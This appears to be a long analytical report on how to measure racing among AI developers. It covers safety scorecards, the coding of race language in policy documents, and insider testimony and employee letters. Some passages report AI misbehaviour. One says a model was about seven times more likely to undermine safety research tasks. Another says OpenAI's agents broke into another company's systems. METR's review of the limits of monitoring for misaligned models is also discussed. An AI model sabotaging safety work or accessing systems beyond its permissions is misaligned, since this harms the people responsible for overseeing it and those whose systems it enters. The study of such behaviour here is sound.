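| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

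Letter grades can exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI's score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 in 2026, but that put it below the 2.3 boundary for a C+. The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Some of the larger grade changes may be due to changes in method. DeepSeek and Z.ai both rose from F to D in the winter 2025 edition. For that edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) began briefing its experts on how Chinese law and technical standards shape what companies disclose, to reduce bias against Chinese firms. It also replaced two indicators with a new set of benchmarks, added three indicators on voluntary commitments, and recruited two new experts. Readers therefore can't tell from the grades alone whether the two companies improved.

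### Whether scorecards agree

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42, an Emirati company, had the third-highest score, 24%, and SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

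Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the winter 2025 index.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks only | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C+ | 20% |
| xAI | 1.17 | D+ | 16% |
| Meta | 1.10 | D+ | 21% |

The two overall rankings put eight of the ten pairs of developers in the same order. Both exceptions involve Meta, which SaferAI ranks slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI. AI Lab Watch, a site run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because they credit only explicit commitments in the framework.

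Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the index's frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and its experts still put Google DeepMind a full letter grade above Meta. The experts may have read the same promises differently than SaferAI did, or let what they knew of the companies' conduct influence their grades. Because the two scorecards share indicators, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The index also borrows from AI Lab Watch for its record of safety research.

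Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, including the data and labour behind them. Its first edition, in October 2023, gave Meta's Llama 2 54 points out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-4 48, Google's PaLM 2 40 and Anthropic's Claude 2 36. This order is nearly the reverse of the safety rankings, partly because Meta had published its model's weights. A high transparency score therefore doesn't show that a company does much to make its models safe.

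The simplest scorecards record whether companies kept a promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. Two people scoring companies this way would almost always agree. But a company that publishes a framework and later removes most of its substance still counts as having kept its promise.

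### Looking closer at fewer companies

In a narrower study, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest results, which is also common at the other two companies. Anthropic disclosed more than they did about whether test questions had leaked into training data, but it no longer gave some details it had included in earlier cards.

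CAISS also found that Anthropic played down bad news in the card. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks, and Anthropic reported this under a reassuring headline. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contained similar setbacks. A race could explain why both companies released models that do worse on some safety tests, but another possible explanation is that more capable models are harder to make safe.

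In October 2026, METR examined a single company in more depth, reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

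METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel working only from published documents would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

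METR accepts no payment for its reviews of developers, but it relies on them for access. Most of the reviews cover one company, so they can't replace a ranking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Repeating that exercise with the same companies would give a better record of change than public grades do.

### Why a low grade is weak evidence of racing

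Mistral came last in 2026, and the index's experts note that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Its grade may reflect its leaders' beliefs about risk rather than competition, as a low safety share may too.

Poorer companies may also score badly because they have fewer people to write policies, run tests and answer surveys. Stelling and colleagues stopped counting research papers and system cards partly because counting them could favour large companies, which publish more.

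Secrecy also makes the scores harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute says it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its experts disagreed about how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on governance. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

These explanations apply more to the level of a company's score than to sudden changes in it. If several companies' scores fell soon after competition intensified, that would be much better evidence of racing than the level alone, provided the scorers had not changed their methods in the meantime.

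### Comparing two editions

The last two editions are unusually easy to compare because the summer 2026 index kept all 35 indicators from winter 2025 and added two, on incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. The other five domains together have the same 28 indicators in both editions.

The institute publishes exact overall scores but mostly letter grades for the domains. The average for the five unchanged domains is (6 × overall score − current harms score) ÷ 5, and the letter grade for current harms is enough to place that average within a narrow range. In winter 2025, OpenAI had an overall score of 2.31 and a C- for current harms, which means a score between 1.7 and 2.0. Its average for the other five domains was therefore between 2.37 and 2.43. In summer 2026, that average was between 2.28 and 2.34. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges, which are accurate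 to within about 0.07 points, or 0.14 for xAI.

| Company | Change in overall score | Change in the five unchanged domains | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | −0.08 | Both times |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | −0.10 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | −0.08 | Both times |
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.39 | Only in 2026 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.43 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | −0.20 | Neither time |
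| xAI | −0.52 | −0.62 | Only in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.53 | Neither time |

Scores fell for seven of the eight companies. The new indicators don't explain this, because the average fall was larger in the unchanged domains (0.21 points) than overall (0.16). Changes in which companies answered the survey may have raised Meta's score and lowered xAI's, but scores also fell for all six companies whose survey behaviour stayed the same.

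The change in the panel is harder to rule out as a cause. Two experts left after the winter edition and one joined. If four people grade a domain and a newcomer who marks 0.4 points lower replaces one of them, the average drops by 0.1. That would be enough to explain the falls at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not the falls of around half a point at xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Those larger falls could have happened if the whole panel became stricter as models grew more dangerous.

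Grades for both risk assessment and information sharing fell at the same six of the eight companies. The lower risk assessment grades suggest that developers cut tests, but some may have run the tests and disclosed less about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frontier labs are disclosing less.

The timing of the drop in grades doesn't show whether competition caused it either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says in the Future of Life Institute's summary that "the capabilities race has become more extreme", but the release data showed no shortening of the typical lead between early 2024 and mid-2026. There is therefore no clear date when competition tightened and grades should have started to fall. Grades also fell least at the leading companies, which have the most reason to watch each other.

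The experts' comments contain better evidence of racing than their grades. The experts report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. That dependence is close to the definition of race intensity. One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, presumably because the new version is more detailed in other ways.

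It therefore helps to record individual practices as well as grades. For example, the index's experts found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials test whether people with access to a model get better at causing harm than people without it, and they are slow because they need human participants. If a developer that used to run them stops, a researcher can ask about that specific decision.

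### Publicity and writing for the grader

The scorers hope to change the behaviour they measure. The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward companies for putting profits ahead of safety, and that making their practices comparable pushes them to improve. Stelling and colleagues add that companies care about their reputation with recruits and regulators, and that one company's commitment makes it harder for others to call the same step impractical. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

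Meta is the most encouraging case. It published a framework in 2025, answered the survey for the first time in 2026, and was the only company to improve between the last two editions. But Meta had also changed its leadership, and laws in California and the European Union were starting to require such frameworks, so publicity may explain little of these changes.

The objection is that companies will write their safety frameworks to score well. Stelling and colleagues concede that public scoring may encourage promises made mainly for their effect on a company's reputation. They point to xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a system card. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the month after the model's release,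 left the limits out.

If developers polish their policies while cutting their tests, their scores could rise as racing increases. A researcher can guard against this by scoring promises and conduct separately. The most useful items on conduct can be checked against a date, such as whether a system card appeared on the day of release and whether outside testers had finished by then. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its flagship model ended only after a period of broad use inside the company, which a researcher could not have learned from its framework.

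## Coding race language in official documents and company policies

The safety frameworks that scorecards grade also contain statements about rivals, as do national strategies, executive orders and speeches. In content analysis, researchers sort passages from these texts into categories under written rules and then count them. Race language is easy to find but takes little effort to produce, so researchers need categories that separate slogans from stated reasons for taking a risk.

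### Writing the rules

Researchers should choose the documents before reading them, for example every national AI strategy since 2017 and every version of each developer's safety framework, because starting from memorable quotations would bias the sample towards race language. They should count laws and executive orders separately from speeches, because a politician can change a slogan without changing policy. Strategies fall somewhere in between. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, warns that they often contain visionary language that goes beyond what a government can soon carry out.

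The coding rules should include examples and counterexamples. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which describes software for finding race language in news articles, gives useful ones. A sentence about a Chinese company beating American ones in speech-processing contests counts as AI competition, but a sentence about the US–China trade war does not, because it isn't about AI. The sentence about contests would still be a poor sign of racing, since a company can win a contest without reacting to anyone.

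Coders working with documents in several languages need a shared glossary. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a comparison of Gulf countries' strategies, used a published codebook and a list of AI terms in English and Arabic. In Chinese texts, the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI) translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so translating it as "AGI" can suggest a grander ambition than the original.

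Two people should then code the same passages independently, without seeing names or dates if possible. Suppose they read 100 passages and decide whether each one gives racing as a reason to drop a safeguard. Both say yes to 6 and no to 84, and they disagree about the other 10, five in each direction. They agree on 90% of all the passages, but on only 6 of the 16 that at least one of them marked yes. Because each says yes to only 11 passages, they would agree about 80% of the time by chance (0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or about 0.5, which is mediocre.

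Software can count words much faster than people can read and code documents. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked 75 groups of related words in OpenAI's public documents year by year. The same method could track "race", "lead" and "beat", but word counts don't show who is racing whom or what the speaker wants to do about it.

### Coding real passages

Three codes cover most race language: a metaphor, a factual claim about a rival, and a reason to drop or avoid a safeguard. A passage can have more than one code. In the table, the words of Senator Ted Cruz and Pete Hegseth come from Arbel and Tokson, and Sam Altman's come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites The New Yorker.

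| Passage | Metaphor | Claim about a rival | Reason to drop or avoid a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Winning the Race" (title of America's AI Action Plan, July 2025) | Yes | No | No |
| China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (Altman to US intelligence officials, 2017) | No | Yes | No |
| "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations" (Cruz, 2025) | Yes | No | Yes, avoid |
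| "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Hegseth) | No | No | Yes, accept less |

Hegseth's sentence is the best evidence of sacrifice in the table, but a search for the word "race" would miss it. The coder has to read the surrounding text, where Hegseth says that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins". Cruz's sentence is weaker evidence, because opposing a new rule is a smaller sacrifice than giving up an existing safeguard.

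Claims about rivals have the advantage of being checkable. Altman used such a claim to argue that OpenAI needed billions in government funding, and an official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Careful coders will disagree about some passages. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Altman calling for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Whether that is a reason to avoid a safeguard depends on which rules he thought would slow OpenAI down, which the quote doesn't specify. Coders should mark such cases as unclear.

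### What published counts show

The largest published count of race language covers news, not official documents. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million American news articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It counted a passage as competitive if a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "battle" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It found 1,702 such passages, more than it found about job losses (688), an economic gold rush (670) or killer robots (480).

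The trend in race language depends on whether one counts passages or measures their share of AI articles. Of the 1,702 passages, 728 are from 2020, but these amounted to only 1.3% of that year's AI articles, and the share had peaked in 2015. The count rose mainly because journalists were writing much more about AI.

The press release distributors PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire supplied 509 of the passages, or 30%. A researcher who read the total as a measure of tension between governments would partly be measuring corporate marketing.

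Companies also seem to use race language more deliberately than other speakers. Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* analysed 300,000 words on AI from the EU, Britain and the United States in 2024. Industry speakers used the image of a race with the same logic every time, while academics and campaigners switched between images. OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan fits this pattern. By Transformer's count, it mentions China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. This repetition is much better evidence of what OpenAI thought would persuade the White House than of whether it was reacting to Chinese companies.

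### Race language in national strategies

In the Action Plan, the White House says the United States is in a race for global dominance and compares this race to the space race. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, shows that the plan supports work on interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity as well as the removal of regulations. Someone who coded only the plan's title and opening page would miss these safeguards.

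President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had a milder title, about advancing American leadership in AI, and AGORA's summary of it emphasises safe development. But his administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior officials "came back to China". Comparing only the two documents would therefore exaggerate how much harder the United States began racing in 2025, because the language changed more than the rivalry did.

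Coders can also misread a binding decision as a reaction to a rival if they rely on how officials explain it afterwards. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, which ended safety reporting requirements for AI companies. His AI adviser David Sacks later said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". DeepSeek released R1 on the same day Trump revoked the order. The release can therefore hardly have caused the decision, though a more general fear of China may have.

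Recommendations from advisers belong in a separate column. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording is about as explicit as race language gets, but the commission only advises Congress.

According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Of the Chinese documents, the 2017 strategy, which set the aim of leading the world by 2030, comes closest to declaring a race, and it was what first alarmed American officials.

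*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) finds that European strategies emphasize ethical governance, while East Asian strategies focus on industry and North American ones on economic competitiveness. Counting the word "race" would not distinguish the Action Plan from Ursula von der Leyen's speech on InvestAI, even though she used the word to deny that Europe had lost.

### Whether race talk can start a race

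Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing. The rhetoric can make careful debate harder and persuade each side that the other is hurrying, which gives both a reason to hurry. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their distinction between the risks of the rhetoric and those of an actual race, and adds that either one makes technical precautions less likely.

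Arbel and Tokson describe a similar mechanism, in which each country's faster investment looks like aggression to the other. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. The White House published the Action Plan during an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. To test this properly, researchers would have to code both countries' documents by date and see whether American race language precedes a change in Chinese policy. The cautious wording of the 2026 five-year plan suggests that any such effect was still small by then.

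ÓhÉigeartaigh later went further, calling the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the people promoting the stronger versions of the story are almost all Western, and that many of them profit from it. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

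Others disagree, at least in part. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between the superpowers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although their companies invest far less than American developers. And a government racing in secret wouldn't announce it in a national strategy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* largely agrees with ÓhÉigeartaigh but limits the claim to China's public statements and behavior. It also points out that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd if it were determined to win.

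The public documents support ÓhÉigeartaigh's view that China is not racing to superintelligence. They are weaker evidence about competition in military AI or exports, where China could be reacting to the United States without mentioning AGI. Even if he is right, the United States may still be racing, because American officials who wrongly believe that China is racing can cut safeguards in response.

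### Clauses that refer to rivals

Some safety frameworks state what a developer may do if its rivals are less careful.

| Document | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully add to severe risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
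| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting some protections itself | None as specific as OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead | Continue development that it would otherwise delay over catastrophic risk | Some commitments apply whatever rivals do |

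These clauses are stronger evidence than slogans because in each one the developer has linked its own safeguards to a rival's conduct, in writing and in advance. They are also embarrassing to publish, whereas talk of beating China can win a company political support in Washington.

Anthropic's clause follows the pattern that Armstrong and colleagues predicted, in which developers are more cautious when their lead is large. Leads among the American companies are small, so the clause's promise to delay may seldom apply.

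The clauses show only what a developer is prepared to do. OpenAI's clause uses the word "may", so a company could keep such an option for years without using it. A researcher should therefore record each clause's trigger, its effect and whether it permits or requires a change, and look for cases where the developer invoked it.

The prominence of a clause also matters. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 made the distinction between acting alone and acting together part of the policy's basic structure. A coder who recorded only whether the policy had a clause about rivals would have seen no change between the two versions.

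### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, some weeks after employees of AI companies asked in an open letter for help in pacing development. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination between governments. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Elon Musk replied that Amodei was "right", and Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that Altman also backed deliberate pacing.

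Amodei's essay needs a separate code for each race because it is cooperative towards other American companies but competitive towards China. He promises that the United States can pace itself without losing its lead, and warns that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He had taken this position before. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier essay in which he called for binding audits of frontier models while presenting AI as a strategic weapon.

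Beijing also objected to the September essay's appeals for a slowdown, calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI. These objections are about American motives and provide little evidence of whether China would slow down if the United States did.

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, but his administration accepted some of the language of safety. On 29 September he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they concern internal controls,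 audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In his November essay, Amodei cited the race with authoritarian states as a reason to reject a pause, but still argued for slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answered the objection about China partly by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Trump had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lead, so a coder can't infer from a claim about a rival whether the speaker wants more caution or less. Counting uses of the word "race" would also be misleading for this essay, because Amodei repeatedly uses "Race to the Top" to mean competition to be safer.

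While executives appealed for a joint slowdown, the largest technology companies left their spending plans for 2026 almost unchanged. The executives may still be sincere, since companies order data centres years ahead and can use them for safety research, and Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training. But with spending plans almost unchanged, the appeals are not evidence that racing has eased. If anything, they are evidence of racing, since an executive who asks for a joint slowdown implies that the company would go slower if its rivals did. Another, less flattering explanation for the appeals is that a joint slowdown would protect whoever is ahead.

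The size of the promised delays is more informative than the wording. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he considers this a slight underestimate.

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has committed on its own to a 14-day wait, as an experiment. In Lifland's model, the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Part of the gap between the two waits may be due to Anthropic wanting to try the idea before extending it. The rest roughly measures, in days,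 how much Anthropic's caution depends on its rivals.

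## Weighing insider testimony, employee letters and expert surveys

Official documents give the reasons a company is willing to publish, but its employees may know others. Suppose Alder moves a launch from 20 June to 6 June and skips a safety test. An outsider who learned both dates could tell that Alder launched two weeks early, but someone who was in the meeting where managers chose the new date may know whether they did so because Birch had announced a new model, chips had arrived early or a big customer was waiting. Insiders may also know about plans that were never made public, such as the original launch date.

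People who speak out often want something to change, though, so their accounts need testing.

### Five tests for testimony

- Direct knowledge: did the speaker take part in the decision, read a document about it or hear about it from a colleague? A safety researcher knows whether the team got the compute it asked for, but may be guessing about why managers refused.
- Specificity: could someone prove the claim wrong? "We are racing" is hard to check. "We cut the test from four weeks to two after Birch's announcement" is much easier.
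- Independent support: do other people confirm the claim from their own knowledge? The eight people who told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shorter tests are worth more than one, unless several of them were repeating the same account.
- Gain and loss: testimony is more credible if it costs the speaker money or a job, and less credible if the speaker has joined a rival.
- Silence: who knows something but has a reason not to talk? Contracts may forbid criticism, and employees who own shares lose money if they damage the company.

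Employees who hold shares in their company have a strong reason to keep quiet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The increase alone comes to more than $350,000 for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September. A lack of complaints from employees at a company like this is therefore weak evidence that it isn't racing.

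### Two warnings from 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it.

Leike had direct knowledge because he ran the team that needed the chips, and Fortune's sources later described the same refused requests. But he joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Anthropic benefits when people doubt OpenAI's safety record. A bigger problem for measuring racing is that he blamed OpenAI's focus on products and didn't name a rival. His statement is good evidence that OpenAI sacrificed safety work, but weak evidence of why it did so.

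In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

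The letter was mainly about money and secrecy. But one signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Kokotajlo had an unusually strong financial reason to stay silent. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. He also said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, which Microsoft first denied and then confirmed. This makes him a more credible witness, but it doesn't confirm his claim about racing, for which he gave no date, decision or rival.

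### What whistleblower protection has changed

After reporters revealed the exit agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the ban on criticism. The release removed one reason for silence, but only for people who had already left.

A California law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, also protects current employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and contracts may not forbid such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

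These changes help regulators more than they help people who study racing. California's protection doesn't cover talking to journalists. It also leaves out many employees who know why a launch date changed, such as product managers. Changing a launch date because of a rival is usually legal, so an employee who saw it happen may have nothing to report.

Starting in 2027, California's attorney general has to produce yearly summaries of the reports. A rise in the number of reports would be hard to interpret, because better protection makes people more willing to come forward even if racing stays the same.

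### A letter that the companies endorsed

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement from July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

Some of them are in a good position to know, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who help set their companies' pace. But the sentence describes pressure without mentioning anything a company did because of it.

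The personal comments on the statement's website are more explicit. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is too strong if it includes short pauses, though it may be true of longer ones. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had paused its training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's six-week delay is another exception.

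Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. In ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI says it agrees with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic says it is glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

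Axios reports that Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. The letter's claim about competitive pressure is therefore partly the companies' own position, whereas the 2024 signatories were criticising their employers. People who signed in 2026 probably risked little, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The signatories have financial reasons both to oppose a slowdown and to support one. Anthropic (2026) had announced in June that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI filed its own application the same month. A slowdown could reduce the value of employees' shares, but the letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and a joint slowdown might protect the companies that are ahead.

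### What 1,386 signatures measure

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171 in a later copy of the page and eventually to 1,386. To calculate a signing rate, a researcher needs each company's signature count and staff numbers from about the same date.

A copy of the list saved on 28 July gives the number of signatories from each of the four best-represented employers. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it had about 4,500 when the letter came out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it hired steadily toward that target, it had about 6,100 in late July. The table uses these figures as ranges.

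| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Staff | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,500–5,300 | 10–12% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500–6,100 | 5–7% |
| Google | 191 | AI staff unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | 62 | AI staff unknown | Unknown |

Dividing the number of signatories by total staff would be misleading for Google and Meta, because they employ so many people outside AI. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Many gave no job title, so the share of researchers who signed is unknown.

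Anthropic's signing rate is roughly twice OpenAI's, but the share of staff who agree with the letter could still be the same at both companies. If nobody signs a letter they disagree with, the signing rate is the share of staff who agree multiplied by the share of those people who sign. Suppose 60% of staff agree at each company, and one in five of those who agree signs at Anthropic, compared with one in ten at OpenAI. The signing rates would then be 12% and 6%. Anthropic's staff may have been more willing to sign because their chief executive and several other founders had signed.

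For the same reason, we can't tell from the 1,386 names how many employees agree. Some people who agree didn't sign because they never saw the letter, dislike petitions or worry about their managers. If we take the 533 Anthropic names at face value, at least 10% of the company's employees agree, and the true share could be as high as 100%.

The signatories don't all agree either. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed mainly to build shared awareness that coordination may be necessary.

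Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was striking that so many staff from different companies agreed. Their agreement is the best argument for taking the letter seriously, because rival companies have different interests. But the signatories all signed a text somebody else had written, so their signatures are not hundreds of independent accounts of competitive pressure. In a record of testimony, it makes sense to enter the letter once and to make a separate entry for any comment that describes a particular decision.

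### Anonymous sources on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the two companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

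The claim most relevant to racing is that employees with direct knowledge of the models fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to training it had delayed.

More than two dozen sources make it unlikely that one unhappy employee invented the dispute. But some sources may have been repeating the same accounts, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The fear that executives will put profits first is also a prediction, and it doesn't by itself show that the company is racing, because a company with no rivals could do the same.

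The report also contains some evidence against the simplest picture of racing, in which companies release every model as soon as they can. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. But Mills also describes a debate about keeping future models for internal use only, and if companies did that, the race could continue out of public view.

### Asking everyone the same question

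A structured survey avoids some of the problems with letters. Everyone answers the same questions, people can express degrees of concern, and the researchers report how they found the participants.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

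The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only the ones they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

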